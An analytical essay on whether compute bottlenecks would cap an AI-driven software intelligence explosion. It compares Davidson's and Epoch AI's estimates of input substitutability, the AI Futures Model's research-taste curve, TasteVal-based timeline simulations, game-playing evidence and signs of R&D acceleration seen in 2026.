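| How the forecaster counts the better judgement | Pace | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| As ten times as much research work | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| As ten times as much experimental computation | 39 | 57 |
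| As ten times as much output from the same inputs | 49 | 57 |

If a laboratory needs a tenth of the computation per finding, its chips do the work of ten times as many, so a saving factor in experimental computation multiplies K and raises the ceiling by the same factor. For example, *TasteVal*'s saving factor of 2.3 would raise a ceiling of 5.7 to 13 if it held for all of a laboratory's research. But when findings are independent, the saving cannot exceed one divided by the hit rate, so a ceiling remains however good selection becomes.

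### Epoch AI's case for a cap and Davidson's replies

*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's argument that compute bottlenecks would soon end an acceleration in software progress. Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of ρ for AI research, so it looked at the rest of the economy, where one input often can't easily replace another. One study of American manufacturing estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital, σ, at 0.7. Since ρ = 1 − 1/σ, this gives a ρ of about −0.4. Epoch AI concluded that bottlenecks this strong would end the acceleration before efficiency improved tenfold.

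Davidson could not tell where the tenfold figure came from, and reconstructed the argument from the ceiling of about 6. He had heard that economic estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling between about 2 and 100.

Davidson doubts that any of these estimates apply. They come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied perhaps twofold, while an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter or faster at thinking. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. If they were right, this change in staff would speed up progress as much as unlimited labour does at ρ = −0.4. Eight guesses are weak evidence that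 the factor is six, but it is hard to see how it could be close to 1.

Manufacturing also has no close counterpart to better experimental design, which lets a laboratory run smaller experiments, stop bad ones early and test better ideas. A washing-machine factory cannot make most of its machines unnecessary by choosing more carefully which ones to build. Davidson therefore finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. This is his strongest argument for experiment selection, but it rests on his own reasoning and conversations with researchers rather than measured savings.

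Davidson also argues that when algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on models of the same ability with the same amount of computation. A sceptic could object that only experiments near the size of the largest models matter, and that better algorithms don't make those more numerous. Davidson replies that such experiments became rarer over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of computation, yet progress did not slow down. This is good evidence that a shortage of large experiments does not strictly limit progress. The shortage may still hold progress back somewhat, because laboratories also hired many more researchers during those years, which could have hidden its effect.

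Some methods only work well at large scale, and a laboratory with fixed hardware might never reach that scale. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) accepts that such methods weaken the case for an explosion. He thinks the effect is small because companies probably measure algorithmic progress every few months, and scale changes little in that time.

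Economists have since tried to estimate ρ for AI research itself. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, fitted two versions of the formula to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In a discussion of the method with readers, they gave an elasticity of 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10, for a calculation that allows for more efficient algorithms. Although this estimate is fairly precise, it leaves the ceiling almost unknown. With α = 0.5, it means a ceiling of about 270. If the elasticity is one standard error lower, the ceiling is about 14, and if it is one standard error higher, the ceiling is too high to matter in practice.

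Davidson guesses that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, which would mean that computation limits an explosion mainly in its later stages. He gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective training computation 100,000-fold within a year.

### Experiments carried out in thought

Davidson also uses an extreme example to show that ρ cannot stay negative indefinitely. With infinitely many AI systems, a laboratory could have them do the arithmetic of a training run themselves, so research work would completely replace experimental computation.

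He calls this a toy example and says it would not be feasible. A language model with 100 billion active parameters performs about 200 billion operations per token. If it needs ten tokens to work out a single multiplication, that multiplication takes two trillion operations. The experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, so the model would need about 8 × 10³¹ operations to work through them in thought. A processor that performs a quadrillion operations a second would take roughly 2.5 billion years.

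The example also assumes that L requires no K, but AI systems need chips to think. A laboratory that moved half of its chips from experiments to running AI researchers would halve its ceiling. Thinking saves computation only when it finds a shortcut, such as recognising from similar results that a change will fail. Even then, it can be poor value. In *TasteVal*'s test of extra thinking, total cost rose by more than efficiency, so a laboratory would have got about 10% less for its money. With larger experiments, the same thinking would be a much smaller share of the cost.

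### Research taste in the AI Futures Model

The original forecasts behind *AI 2027* estimated how long each advance would take human researchers, then divided that time by an assumed speed-up from AI. The part that forecast when AI would match the best programmers counted labour as an input but not experimental computation. In December 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland and two colleagues replaced these forecasts with the AI Futures Model, which includes both. With Lifland's settings, the new model moved that milestone back by three to five years, about one of which came from adding experimental computation.

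The new model combines coding labour and experimental computation with the formula above, using a median ρ of −0.155. It then multiplies the result by research taste, the average value of the experiments a researcher selects. Taste therefore raises the pace directly, while the gains from extra coding soon approach the ceiling. The height of that ceiling is very uncertain. The model's 90% interval for the pace with unlimited coding labour is 2 to 201.

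The median researcher has a taste of 1, and the best in a thousand, who is 3.1 standard deviations above the median, has a taste of 3.7. Beyond the human range the model extends the same curve, so that each further standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.5:

T = 3.7^(z/3.1)

where z is the number of standard deviations above the median. The table shows what this gives without the limit that the model also applies.

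| Level | Standard deviations above the median | Taste |
|---|---|---|
| Best human researcher in a thousand | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| "Superintelligent AI researcher" in the model | 9.3 | 51 |
| A factor like the one in chess | 16.4 | 1,000 |

If one in twenty of the median researcher's experiments succeeds, choosing only experiments that succeed would raise the success rate by a factor of 20. The rest of a taste of 51 would have to come from more informative experiments or more valuable findings.

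The evidence for the curve is a survey of about 12 people, which one of the modellers said to take with a huge grain of salt. Their answers fit an exponential curve within the human range, since the gain per standard deviation was almost the same between the 90th percentile and the top as between the median and the top. Nobody can check the curve at 9 standard deviations, because no researcher exists at that level.

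The limit has little effect near the human range, but as taste rises further, the limit makes it grow more slowly than the formula alone would. The survey provides no way to measure the limit, so its position is an assumption about how good judgement could become. The modellers report that such limits usually don't change the time to superintelligence much, so most of the forecast depends on the exponential part.

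They have other doubts about the model. Many of its settings are intuitive guesses. It averages taste across a company's researchers, although the best few may set the direction for everyone, and it leaves out how people and AI might complement each other's judgement. Kokotajlo was also uneasy about inferring AI's skill at choosing experiments from the length of coding tasks it can complete. He would have preferred to extrapolate from measurements of how much AI speeds up programmers.

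### What changes when TasteVal supplies the rate

How good taste is at any moment matters less to the forecast than how quickly it improves. Let m be the number of times taste doubles when effective computation, meaning training computation adjusted for better algorithms, doubles once. Let β describe how much harder further progress becomes as software improves. If computation is fixed and only taste improves, each doubling of the pace takes

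b = 2^(β/m − 1)

times as long as the one before. If m is greater than β, b is below 1 and the doublings get faster and faster. The modellers call this a taste-only singularity.

Lifland's median settings in December 2025 were m = 0.248 and β = 0.315, so each doubling took about 20% longer than the last. Raising m by about 27% would have been enough to reverse this, making each doubling faster than the last. The doublings got faster in 38% of the simulations with his range of settings.

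*TasteVal* measures progress against the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score for general ability. Since December 2025, the compute multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 points on the index. Kokotajlo's settings from August 2026 assumed about 8 points. Jaffe and Sherburn put their figure into his version of the model and ran 10,000 simulations:

| | Kokotajlo's settings | With *TasteVal*'s rate |
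|---|---|---|
| Chance of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median arrival of superintelligence | 2030.5 | 2028.9 |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

The paper describes the result as a naive extrapolation rather than a forecast. The extrapolation holds only if the compute multiplier grows as fast per ECI point in a frontier laboratory as it does on the benchmark's small, quickly scored tasks. The recent trend must also continue, and skills that the benchmark leaves out, such as choosing problems, must improve at the same rate.

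The choice of measure matters as much as these assumptions. The models' final scores doubled only every 14.6 months, or roughly every 16 to 22 points at the pace the index has been rising. This is much slower than Kokotajlo assumed, so using final scores would have lowered the chance of a singularity instead of raising it. Neither measure quite suits the forecasting model, because final scores depend on where the scale puts zero and the compute multiplier depends on how hard the last bit of progress was for the expert.

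Jaffe and Sherburn also applied their result to an economic model by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, in which AI progress sustains itself only if the natural logarithm of research effort rises by more than 0.154 per ECI point. Cunningham's team had estimated a rise of about 0.09, not counting taste. *TasteVal*'s rate adds 0.151, scaled down by the share of research spending that goes to AI-directed experiments. In a fully automated laboratory, this addition would be enough to make progress self-sustaining for most of the values that Cunningham's team considers plausible for the return to better researchers. If a third of spending still goes to human researchers, it is enough only for the upper half of that range, and not for any of it once experiments account for more than about 30% of spending.

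### What the games could add to these numbers

Jones's experiments with Hex could give Davidson some support, because training kept replacing search at the same rate until there was no search left to cut. Inputs in the production function behave this way when ρ = 0 and there is no ceiling. But both inputs in Hex were computation, and the program could learn from as many exact results as it had time to produce. The experiments show that judgement can replace trials this smoothly in a closed game, which research is not.

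In the same experiments, the saving in Hex doubled 1.18 times for each doubling of training computation. Used as m, that figure would be almost five times Lifland's 0.248. With his β, each doubling of the pace would then take 40% less time than the last. This value is unsuitable for forecasting, because a research system can't run millions of trials using few resources, as a game-playing system can. It does show that the model's outcome depends on how closely research resembles a game, which the game results can't establish.

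AlphaGo Zero gives some support to Epoch AI's position, because search added more Elo points to its strong network than to the original AlphaGo's weaker one. Trials remained very valuable to a system with excellent judgement, as they would if computation and judgement were complements. However, Elo points do not measure research output, so this result cannot be used to estimate ρ.

Game-playing AI is most useful as evidence about the limit on research taste. It shows that a machine's judgement can keep improving after it reaches the level of the best people, but not how far beyond that level research judgement could go. The thousandfold gap in chess is no guide to that, because it is measured against Stockfish rather than a median human researcher.

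### Signs of acceleration in 2026

Forecasters can also look for savings in the overall pace of progress. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) puts the speed-up at roughly twofold. METR guessed that this was mostly due to AI, and growth in training computation did not speed up. Davidson takes this as evidence against the most extreme view of bottlenecks but not against a cap at several times today's pace. This is consistent with the formula, in which a twofold speed-up contradicts only values of ρ below −1 when α = 0.5.

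Outsiders cannot check how much of this came from better experiments. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) released the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models, which measures how badly they predict text before any further training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR's analysts Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a line with one bend to the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. If the losses are in natural logarithms, the typical probability that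 a model gave to the correct next token used to rise by 2% a year and now rises by 17%.

Better experiment selection could produce such a bend, but so could a backlog of unused discoveries. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied existing discoveries, and then used computing power that it couldn't use before. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, only that another explanation would have to fit the evidence better. The older data are consistent with this. As Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so part of the steep fall may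 be catching up. He also notes that the test sample was small and that OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens.

Loss also depends on more than research judgement. A larger model trained for longer predicts better even if nobody has discovered anything, and better data helps too. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Improvements in data made training 12 times as efficient, while improvements in the models made it 3.7 times as efficient. Researchers find some of the better data through experiments, but some of it comes from collecting more of the web.

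Loss also leaves out a large part of AI research. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Experiments that improve this later stage of training therefore do not affect loss. Broader measures of ability do not show the bend seen in loss. METR's tentative explanation, reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens.

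Even if research alone had caused the faster fall, the curve would not show whether AI had chosen experiments better. A laboratory that ran seven times as many experiments with the same judgement could produce the same curve as one that ran no more than before but learned seven times as much from each. To distinguish the two cases, an outsider would need to know how much computation the experiments behind each improvement used, including failed ones.
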